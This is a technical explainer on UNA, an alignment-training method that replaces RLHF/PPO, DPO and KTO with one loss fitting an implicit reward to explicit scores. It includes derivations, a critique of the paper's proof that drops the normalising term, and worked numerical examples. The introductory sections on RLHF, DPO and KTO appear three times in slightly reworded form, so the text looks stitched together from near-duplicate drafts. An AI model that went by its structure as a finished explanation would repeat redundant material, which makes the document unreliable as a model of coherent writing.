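# UNA: one supervised objective for RLHF/PPO, DPO and KTO

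## RLHF, DPO and KTO, and the loss UNA offers in their place

UNA, short for UNified Alignment, is a method for training large language models on feedback about their answers. Zhichao Wang, Bin Bi and colleagues at Salesforce and Xiamen University published it in August 2024. A model first learns to predict text from trillions of words or word-pieces (pretraining), then learns to imitate good answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from judgements about which answers are better. RLHF, DPO and KTO are three methods for this last stage. Each has its own training procedure, and DPO and KTO each accept only one kind of feedback. UNA replaces them with a single procedure that computes a reward from the model's own probabilities, then adjusts the model until that reward matches a score from outside.

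The first three versions of the paper, dated 27 August 2024, 30 September 2024 and 5 April 2025, are titled *UNA*, with a subtitle about unifying the three methods through a "generalized" implicit reward function. A later revision has a new title, *A Unified Supervised Framework for Efficient LLM Alignment Across Feedback Types*, three more authors and different tables. The April 2025 text (the 2025 version) presents UNA mainly as a way to merge three algorithms. The retitled text (the 2026 version) puts more emphasis on the feedback itself, especially numerical scores, which people sometimes collect but rarely train on directly. The core method is the same in both.

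### RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This makes it a policy, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces a model writes one at a time. This product is usually tiny, so the formulas use logarithms.

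RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has two stages. In the first, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a number r_φ(x, y), so that its numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

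P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. The zero point of such a reward model is therefore arbitrary, which will cause a problem later.

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

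E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes drift from the reference policy. It is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, multiplied by the weight β. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

The usual algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities in small, capped steps. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts how much reward a half-written response will end up earning, so that an update can distinguish a response that did better than expected from one that scored well because the prompt was easy. All this takes a lot of memory and compute. In *Reinforcement Learning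 for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note that PPO holds four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value) and needs fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step. UNA's first two authors also worked on that survey, and these demands are a large part of the motivation for UNA.

### DPO and KTO

DPO, or direct preference optimization, dates from 2023 and gets rid of most of that machinery with some algebra. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best possible policy is

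π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference policy, multiply up the responses with high reward, and divide by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. That divisor is the normalising term Z(x). It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it directly. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

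The first term on the right is the implicit reward, a score that comes entirely from the probabilities of two language models. The second is the awkward one, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the awkward term drops out of the subtraction. What remains is a loss that any ordinary training loop can minimise:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

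DPO therefore needs no reward model, no value model and no new responses during training, just a file of preference pairs. This limits it to paired data, and it also loses information, because a pair records which response won but not by how much.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) works from a single response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point. With only one response there is nothing to subtract, so KTO supplies a reference point z_0 instead. Leaving out two constants that weight the good and bad examples, its loss is

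1 − σ( β [log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z_0] ) for a thumbs up,

and the same with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed for a thumbs down. The reference point is the KL divergence between policy and reference, which is to say the average amount by which the policy has already shifted. A liked response lowers the loss to the extent that its log-ratio stands above that average. In practice KTO gets a rough estimate of z_0 from each training batch, by matching prompts with responses that belong to *other* prompts and averaging the log-ratios.

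*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the same team's follow-up to UNA, describes KTO as estimating Z(x) from several responses to the same prompt, and an appendix to the 2026 version also says that KTO estimates Z(x) by averaging over samples. These descriptions are loose, because KTO needs only one response per prompt and estimates a KL divergence, which is different from log Z(x). I suppose the descriptions come from the similar role the two quantities play, since each is a baseline against which an implicit reward is compared.

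## RLHF, DPO and KTO, and the loss UNA offers in their place

UNA (UNified Alignment) is a method for training large language models on feedback about their answers. Zhichao Wang, Bin Bi and colleagues at Salesforce and Xiamen University published it in August 2024. A model learns from judgements about which answers are better only after it has learned to predict text from trillions of words or word-pieces (pretraining) and to imitate good answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning). By 2024 developers had several methods for this last stage, including RLHF, DPO and KTO, each with its own training procedure and feedback requirements. UNA replaces them with a single procedure that computes a reward from the model's own probabilities, then adjusts the model until that reward matches an external score.

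The paper, titled *UNA* with a subtitle about unifying the three methods through a "generalized" implicit reward function, first appeared on 27 August 2024 and was revised on 30 September 2024 and 5 April 2025. A later revision has a new title, *A Unified Supervised Framework for Efficient LLM Alignment Across Feedback Types*, three more authors and different tables. The April 2025 text (the 2025 version) presents UNA mainly as a way to merge three algorithms. The retitled text (the 2026 version) puts more emphasis on the feedback, particularly numerical scores, which people sometimes collect but rarely train on directly. The core method is the same in both.

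### RLHF

A language model can be treated as a policy, π_θ(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word-pieces a model writes one at a time). This product is usually very small, so the formulas use logarithms.

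RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has two stages. In the first, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a number r_φ(x, y), so that its numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

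P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The zero point of such a reward model is therefore arbitrary, which matters for UNA.

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

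E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. It equals β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. Without the penalty, training could push the policy toward strange text that the reward model overrates.

The usual algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities in small steps. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts how much reward a half-written response will earn, so that an update can distinguish a response that is better than expected from one that scored well because the prompt was easy. All this takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,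 Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value), plus fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step. Wang and Bi worked on both that survey and UNA, and these requirements are a large part of the case for UNA.

### DPO and KTO

DPO, or direct preference optimization, dates from 2023 and gets rid of most of that machinery with some algebra. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best possible policy is

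π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference policy, multiply up the responses with high reward, and divide by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. That divisor is the normalising term Z(x). It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it directly. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

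The first term on the right is the implicit reward, a score that comes entirely from the probabilities of two language models. The second is the awkward one, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the awkward term drops out of the subtraction. What remains is a loss that an ordinary training loop can minimise:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

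DPO therefore needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, with no reward model, value model or new responses during training. However, it cannot directly use feedback on single responses, and it loses information because a pair records which response was preferred but not by how much.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) works from a single response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point. With only one response there is nothing to subtract, so KTO supplies a reference point z_0 instead. Leaving out two constants that weight the good and bad examples, its loss is

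1 − σ( β [ log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z_0 ] )

for a thumbs up, and the same with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed for a thumbs down. The reference point is the KL divergence between policy and reference, which is to say the average amount by which the policy has already shifted. A liked response lowers the loss to the extent that its log-ratio stands above that average. In practice KTO gets a rough estimate of z_0 from each training batch, by matching prompts with responses that belong to *other* prompts and averaging the log-ratios.

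*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that extends UNA to supervised fine-tuning, describes KTO as estimating Z(x) from several responses to the same prompt. This description is loose, because KTO needs only one response per prompt and estimates a KL divergence, not log Z(x). Both quantities serve as baselines for an implicit reward, which is probably where the description comes from.

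### UNA's loss for each kind of feedback

UNA keeps DPO's implicit reward and leaves out the β log Z(x) term altogether (whether it may do so depends on the paper's proof). So the implicit reward is simply

r_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

and the general loss is

L_UNA = E[ g( r_φ(x, y), r_θ(x, y) ) ]

where r_φ is now any explicit reward, meaning any score from outside the policy: a human rating, the output of a reward model, or a grade from another language model. The function g measures the gap between the two rewards, and the user picks it to suit the feedback.

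For preference pairs, UNA uses the loss −log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ). Substituting the expressions for the two implicit rewards gives exactly the DPO loss. The 2025 version therefore lists the two methods in a single results row, "DPO (UNA-pairwise)", while the 2026 version lists them in separate rows with identical numbers.

The pairwise loss doesn't directly fit UNA's general template, which compares an implicit reward with an explicit one. It compares two implicit rewards, and the human judgement enters only through the labels "winner" and "loser". Treating "y_w won" as an explicit score of 1 for the pair would restore the form, but that score would then be compared with the difference between two responses' rewards, not the reward of one response. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) presents UNA as a single regression objective,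 then switches to a logistic loss for pairs, which recovers DPO. Calling UNA a single objective is generous, since it is a template for different losses that share the implicit reward.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback fits the template better. The explicit reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The 2025 version takes these labels from paired data, giving each chosen response a 1 and each rejected response a 0, and doesn't use the pairing after that. The gap is either the mean squared error (MSE), which is (σ(r_θ) − label)² for one response, or the binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is −log σ(r_θ) for a good response and −log(1 − σ(r_θ)) for a bad one.

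On binary data, UNA's MSE loss for each response is the square of KTO's loss with the reference point z_0 set to zero. For a liked response, KTO's loss is then 1 − σ(r_θ) and UNA's is (1 − σ(r_θ))²; for a disliked response, the losses are σ(r_θ) and σ(r_θ)². With BCE, the gradient with respect to a response's log-probability is proportional to the error, which is the label minus σ(r_θ). MSE multiplies that error by a further 2σ(r_θ)(1 − σ(r_θ)), which approaches zero when the sigmoid is near 0 or 1, so it corrects a policy that is badly wrong about a response much more weakly than BCE does.

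Neither DPO nor KTO covers feedback given as scores. The 2025 version of UNA takes its scores from HelpSteer2, where human annotators grade each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and Bi's team rescale the grades to between 0 and 1, combine them into one weighted number, and fit the implicit reward to that number with MSE. DPO treats a pair of responses scored 0.9 and 0.8 the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1, because the first response wins in both. UNA fits the second response's reward to 0.8 in one pair and 0.1 in the other.

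All of that is offline training, on responses and scores that somebody collected beforehand. Online UNA is the replacement for PPO. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, a reward model scores it, the policy and the reference policy supply the implicit reward, and the update shrinks the squared gap between the two rewards. There is no value model, so three models sit in memory where PPO needs four. (The reward model is still there, and so is the slow business of generating text during training.)

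The 2025 version describes this as turning an unstable reinforcement learning problem into a stable supervised one. The change is smaller than it sounds. In their survey, Wang and colleagues work out the gradient of the RLHF objective and find that each sampled response should move the policy along

( r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Now take the plain squared error between r and the implicit reward, treat the sampled responses as fixed data, and differentiate. The downhill direction is the same expression times 2β. If the responses come fresh from the current policy, then, online UNA with raw rewards *is* a policy-gradient method, about the simplest there is, and its real differences from PPO are the missing value model and the missing limits on step size. (Put the rewards through a sigmoid first and the match stops being exact.)

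### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The human scores lie between 0 and 1, but the implicit reward, β times a log-ratio, can be any real number, so the two should not be compared directly. A thumbs down has an explicit reward of 0, and a raw implicit reward of 0 means that the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy did. Training on a thumbs down would therefore teach the model to keep the bad response as likely as it was under the reference policy, instead of making it less likely. BCE could not be used, because it only works for numbers between 0 and 1.

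The sigmoid in the formulas above is the fix, and the UFT paper writes it out. There Wang and colleagues treat each example answer from supervised fine-tuning as a response with the top score of 1, and the loss for it is

( σ( β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) − 1 )²

The 2026 version also suggests this. It uses separate symbols for "rewards" and "scores", which are normalised rewards, with an explicit and an implicit symbol for each.

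For example, suppose a response has a score of 0.6 and β is 0.03, the value the 2025 version uses for score feedback. The loss reaches zero when σ(β × log-ratio) = 0.6, which means β × log-ratio = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 and the log-ratio is about 13.5. The trained policy should then make the whole response e^13.5, or roughly 740,000, times as probable as the reference policy did. For a 200-token response, each token becomes about 7 per cent more probable on average.

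With the same β, the target log-ratio is about 73 for a score of 0.9, zero for 0.5, and about −37 for 0.25. Labels of 1 and 0 have no finite target, so the loss keeps pushing the log-ratio up or down throughout training, though more and more weakly. The UFT paper relies on this when it argues that its loss can replace supervised fine-tuning, which also keeps raising the probability of the example answer.

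In RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In UNA, it also sets the conversion rate between scores and log-probabilities, so lowering it from 0.03 to 0.01 triples every target, raising the 13.5 to about 40.5.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that if the reference policy gives a good response almost no probability, this ratio can drive the implicit reward towards infinity and destabilise the fit. That concern seems to me overstated for the sigmoid form.

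## RLHF, DPO and KTO, and the loss UNA offers in their place

UNA (UNified Alignment) is a method for training large language models on feedback about their answers. Zhichao Wang, Bin Bi and colleagues at Salesforce and Xiamen University published it in August 2024. A model first learns to predict text from trillions of words or word-pieces (pretraining), then learns to imitate good answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from judgements about which answers are better. By 2024 developers had several methods for this last stage, including RLHF, DPO and KTO, each with its own training procedure and feedback requirements. UNA replaces them with a single procedure that computes a reward from the model's own probabilities and adjusts the model until that reward matches an external score.

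The paper, titled *UNA* with a subtitle about unifying the three methods through a "generalized" implicit reward function, first appeared on 27 August 2024 and was revised on 30 September 2024 and 5 April 2025. A later revision has a new title, *A Unified Supervised Framework for Efficient LLM Alignment Across Feedback Types*, three more authors and different tables. The April 2025 text (the 2025 version) presents UNA mainly as a way to merge three algorithms. The retitled text (the 2026 version) focuses more on the feedback itself, particularly numerical scores, which people sometimes collect but rarely train on directly. The core method is the same in both.

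### RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model is called a policy and written π_θ(y|x), where θ is its adjustable weights. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word-pieces a model writes one at a time). This product is usually tiny, so the formulas use logarithms.

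RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has two stages. In the first, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a number r_φ(x, y), so that its numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

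P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

σ is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so the zero point of such a reward model is arbitrary, which matters for UNA.

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

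E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy. It is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

The usual algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's probabilities while limiting the size of each change. It also trains a value model to predict how much reward a half-written response will earn, so that an update can distinguish a response that is better than expected from one that scores well because the prompt is easy. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning for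 LLM Post-Training*, PPO keeps four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value) and needs fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step. Bi also worked on that survey, and these heavy memory and computing requirements are a large part of the case for UNA.

### DPO and KTO

DPO, or direct preference optimization, dates from 2023 and gets rid of most of that machinery with some algebra. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward r, the best possible policy is

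π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference policy, multiply up the responses with high reward, and divide by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. That divisor is the normalising term Z(x). It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it directly. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

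The first term on the right is the implicit reward, a score that comes entirely from the probabilities of two language models. The second is the awkward one, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the awkward term drops out of the subtraction. What remains is a loss that an ordinary training loop can minimise:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

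DPO therefore needs no reward model, value model or new responses during training, just a file of preference pairs. However, it works only with pairs, and a pair records which response won but not by how much.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) works from a single response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described people as judging outcomes by gains and losses from a reference point. With only one response there is nothing to subtract, so KTO supplies a reference point z_0 instead. Leaving out two constants that weight the good and bad examples, its loss is

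1 − σ( β ( log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z_0 ) )

for a thumbs up, and the same with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed for a thumbs down. The reference point is the KL divergence between policy and reference, which is to say the average amount by which the policy has already shifted. A liked response lowers the loss to the extent that its log-ratio stands above that average. In practice KTO gets a rough estimate of z_0 from each training batch, by matching prompts with responses that belong to *other* prompts and averaging the log-ratios.

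*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the same team's extension of UNA to supervised fine-tuning, describes KTO as estimating Z(x) from several responses to the same prompt. This description is loose, because KTO needs only one response per prompt and estimates a KL divergence, which is a different quantity from log Z(x). Both quantities serve as baselines for an implicit reward, which is probably where the description comes from.

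### UNA's loss for each kind of feedback

UNA keeps DPO's implicit reward and leaves out the β log Z(x) term altogether (whether it may do so depends on the paper's proof). So the implicit reward is simply

r_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

and the general loss is

L_UNA = E[ g( r_φ(x, y), r_θ(x, y) ) ]

where r_φ is now any explicit reward, meaning any score from outside the policy: a human rating, the output of a reward model, or a grade from another language model. The function g measures the gap between the two rewards, and the user picks it to suit the feedback.

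For preference pairs, UNA uses the loss −log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ). Writing out the two implicit rewards gives exactly the DPO loss. The 2025 version therefore reports both methods in a single results row, "DPO (UNA-pairwise)", while the 2026 version lists them in separate rows with the same numbers.

The pairwise loss does not fit the general template, which compares an implicit reward with an explicit one. The pairwise loss compares two implicit rewards, and the human judgement enters only through the labels "winner" and "loser". Treating "y_w won" as an explicit score of 1 for the pair would restore the form, but that score would then be compared with the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, not the reward of one response. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) presents UNA as a single regression objective, but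 for pairs it switches to a logistic loss that recovers DPO. UNA is therefore a template for several losses that share the implicit reward, rather than a single objective.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback fits better. The explicit reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. In the 2025 version, these labels come from paired data, with 1 for each chosen response and 0 for each rejected response, and the pairing is not used after that. The gap is then measured by either the mean squared error (MSE), which for one response is (σ(r_θ) − label)², or the binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is −log σ(r_θ) for a good response and −log(1 − σ(r_θ)) for a bad one.

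If KTO's reference point z_0 is set to zero, its loss is 1 − σ(r_θ) for a liked response and σ(r_θ) for a disliked one. On binary data, UNA with MSE squares these losses. With BCE, the gradient with respect to a response's log-probability is proportional to the error, label minus σ(r_θ). MSE multiplies that error by a further 2σ(r_θ)(1 − σ(r_θ)), which approaches zero when the sigmoid is near 0 or 1. So when a policy is badly wrong about a response, BCE gives a strong correction and MSE a weak one.

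Neither DPO nor KTO covers feedback given as scores. The 2025 version takes its scores from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators grade each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and Bi's team rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1, combine them into a single weighted score, and fit the implicit reward to that score with MSE. DPO treats a pair of responses scored 0.9 and 0.8 the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1, because the first response wins in both. UNA's target for the second response is 0.8 in one pair and 0.1 in the other.

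All of that is offline training, on responses and scores that somebody collected beforehand. Online UNA is the replacement for PPO. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, a reward model scores it, the policy and the reference policy supply the implicit reward, and the update shrinks the squared gap between the two rewards. There is no value model, so three models sit in memory where PPO needs four. (The reward model is still there, and so is the slow business of generating text during training.)

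The 2025 version describes this as turning an unstable reinforcement learning problem into a stable supervised one. The change is smaller than it sounds. In their survey, Wang and colleagues work out the gradient of the RLHF objective and find that each sampled response should move the policy along

( r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Now take the plain squared error between r and the implicit reward, treat the sampled responses as fixed data, and differentiate. The downhill direction is the same expression times 2β. If the responses come fresh from the current policy, then, online UNA with raw rewards *is* a policy-gradient method, about the simplest there is, and its real differences from PPO are the missing value model and the missing limits on step size. (Put the rewards through a sigmoid first and the match stops being exact.)

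### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The human scores lie between 0 and 1, while the implicit reward, β times a log-ratio, can be any real number. A thumbs down has an explicit reward of 0, but a raw implicit reward of 0 means that the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy does. If the two were compared directly, training on a thumbs down would teach the model to keep the bad response's probability at the reference level instead of lowering it. BCE would not work at all, since it requires numbers between 0 and 1.

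The sigmoid in the binary losses is the fix, and the UFT paper writes it out. There Wang and colleagues treat each example answer from supervised fine-tuning as a response with the top score of 1, and the loss for it is

( σ( β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) − 1 )²

The notation in the 2026 version also supports this. It has separate symbols for rewards and scores, both explicit and implicit, and a score is a normalised reward.

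If a response has a score of 0.6 and β is 0.03, the value the 2025 version uses for score feedback, the loss reaches zero when σ(β × log-ratio) = 0.6. Inverting the sigmoid gives β × log-ratio = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so the log-ratio is about 13.5. The trained policy then assigns the whole response roughly 740,000 times the probability that the reference policy does. For a 200-token response, this means each token is about 7 per cent more probable on average.

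With the same β, a score of 0.9 has a target log-ratio of about 73, and a score of 0.25 has one of about −37. Labels of 1 and 0 have no finite target, so the loss keeps pushing the log-ratio up for 1 and down for 0 throughout training, though more and more weakly. The UFT paper relies on this to argue that its loss can stand in for supervised fine-tuning, which also keeps increasing the probability of the example answer.

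In RLHF, β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In UNA, it also sets the scale between scores and log-probabilities, so lowering it from 0.03 to 0.01 triples every target, raising the target of 13.5 to about 40.5.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* raises the concern that the log-ratio can grow towards infinity when the reference policy gives a good response almost no probability. The sigmoid makes this less of a concern because it limits how much a huge ratio can affect the squared error. The policy also starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the ratio starts at 1 however improbable the response is.

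The sigmoid introduces a fixed neutral point, which DPO does not need. For every prompt, a score of exactly 0.5 has a target log-ratio of zero, so responses that score above 0.5 should become more probable than they were, and those below it less probable. If a prompt has two responses, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, DPO pushes the second down because it is the less preferred response, while UNA starts by pushing both up. When the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary, whether a response falls above or below 0.5 depends on how the model's output is normalised.

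## Theory: the proof and the dropped normalising term

DPO can ignore β log Z(x) because it uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the term cancels in that difference. UNA compares the implicit reward of a single response with a fixed number, so the term does not cancel and omitting it needs a separate justification. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) offers a short proof, which appears in both the 2025 and 2026 versions and is algebraically correct until the last step.

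### The proof

Take one prompt x. The RLHF objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Since r is the same thing as β log e^(r/β), both parts fit inside one logarithm:

objective = −β Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · log( π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) )

The next step uses the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers a_i and b_i with totals a and b, it states that

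Σ a_i log(a_i/b_i) ≥ a log(a/b)

with equality only when the ratio a_i/b_i is the same for every i. Here the a_i are the policy's probabilities, which total 1, and the b_i are the terms π_ref · e^(r/β), which total Z(x). So the objective can't exceed β log Z(x), and a policy reaches that ceiling when

π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) = 1/λ

for every response y, where λ is a constant. Solving for the reward gives

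r(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log λ

Wang and colleagues then take the special case λ = 1. The last term vanishes and UNA's implicit reward is left.

### What λ = 1 assumes

Nobody gets to choose λ. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, and summing the equality condition over all responses gives Z(x)/λ = 1, so λ = Z(x). Put that back into the formula for the reward and the result is DPO's formula, normalising term included. Setting λ = 1 therefore means assuming that

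Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) = 1

for every prompt. This is a condition on the reward, and most rewards fail it. Raw scores between 0 and 1 fail it unless every response scores 0, because e^(r/β) is never below 1 for such scores and exceeds 1 for any positive one. In general, the reference policy's average reward has to be zero or negative.

The 2025 version explains λ = 1 as the case where the implicit and explicit rewards are exactly the same. This is correct in that if any policy's implicit reward is used as the explicit reward, RLHF returns the same policy. But in practice the explicit reward comes from annotators or a reward model. If it doesn't satisfy the condition, no policy has an implicit reward that matches it on every response, so fitting one to the other can only give an approximate match.

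The DPO paper also uses a reward for which Z(x) = 1. It defines two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Because the equivalence is a definition, it doesn't need the rigorous proof that an appendix to the 2026 version says is missing. The result that did need proof is that the optimal policies agree, and the appendix accepts it. DPO can use any of the equivalent rewards because its data are comparisons, and equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons. UNA can't, because its data are numerical scores, and shifting the reward changes the scores it predicts.

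Appendix D of the 2026 version nearly acknowledges all this. It repeats the proof with an arbitrary function of the prompt, f(x), added to the reward formula, then requires the probabilities to sum to one. This gives Z(x) = λe^(f(x)/β), so f(x) + β log λ = β log Z(x), and the formula is DPO's again. The main text accordingly calls UNA's reward a special case and a strict subset of DPO's. The original title called UNA's implicit reward function "generalized", although it is less general than DPO's.

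(The appendix also has a slip. To keep the sum finite over infinitely many responses, it requires f(x) to be larger than the highest reward. That makes λ smaller than 1, which rules out UNA's own case, where f(x) = 0 and λ = 1. The requirement is unnecessary anyway, since any reward with an upper limit keeps the sum finite.)

### A two-response example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal RLHF policy gives the response with reward 1 a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731.

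Now fit the implicit reward to the raw rewards by squared error, with equal weight on the two responses. If p is the probability of the better one, the loss is

(1 − log 2p)² + (0 − log 2(1 − p))²

A perfect fit would make the better response e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as before and leave the other at 0.5. The two probabilities would then add up to about 1.86, which is Z(x) in this example. Since they have to add up to 1, the fit settles at p ≈ 0.657. Shifting both rewards by the same amount moves the fit, though it leaves RLHF's answer alone:

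| Rewards | RLHF optimum | Squared-error fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.657 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.599 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.731 | 0.792 |
| 0.380 and −0.620 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The last row is the original pair with log Z(x) ≈ 0.620 subtracted from each reward. Both targets are then attainable, and the loss falls to zero.

The raw fit also depends on how often each response appears in the data. With rewards of 1 and 0, the fitted probability of the better response rises from 0.657 to about 0.818 if that response makes up 90% of the examples. With log Z(x) subtracted, the fitted probability is 0.731 whatever the proportions, because the loss at that value is zero and reweighting the examples keeps it at zero.

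### What the sigmoid changes

With the sigmoid, a score s acts as a raw reward of log(s/(1 − s)), so scores below 0.5 now count as negative rewards. However, the zero point is the same for every prompt, while the correct one, β log Z(x), depends on how well the reference policy already does on that prompt.

Suppose the reference policy's usual answer deserves a score of 0.8 on an easy prompt and 0.3 on a hard one. UNA sets a target above the current probability for a below-average answer to the easy prompt, worth 0.7, and a target below it for an unusually good answer to the hard prompt, worth 0.45. RLHF could well make the first answer less likely and the second more likely.

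In terms of scores, the condition Z(x) = 1 requires (s/(1 − s))^(1/β) to average 1 over the reference policy's responses. With β = 0.03, this quantity is about 740,000 for a response that scores 0.6, so the condition fails if even one in 700,000 responses scores 0.6 or more.

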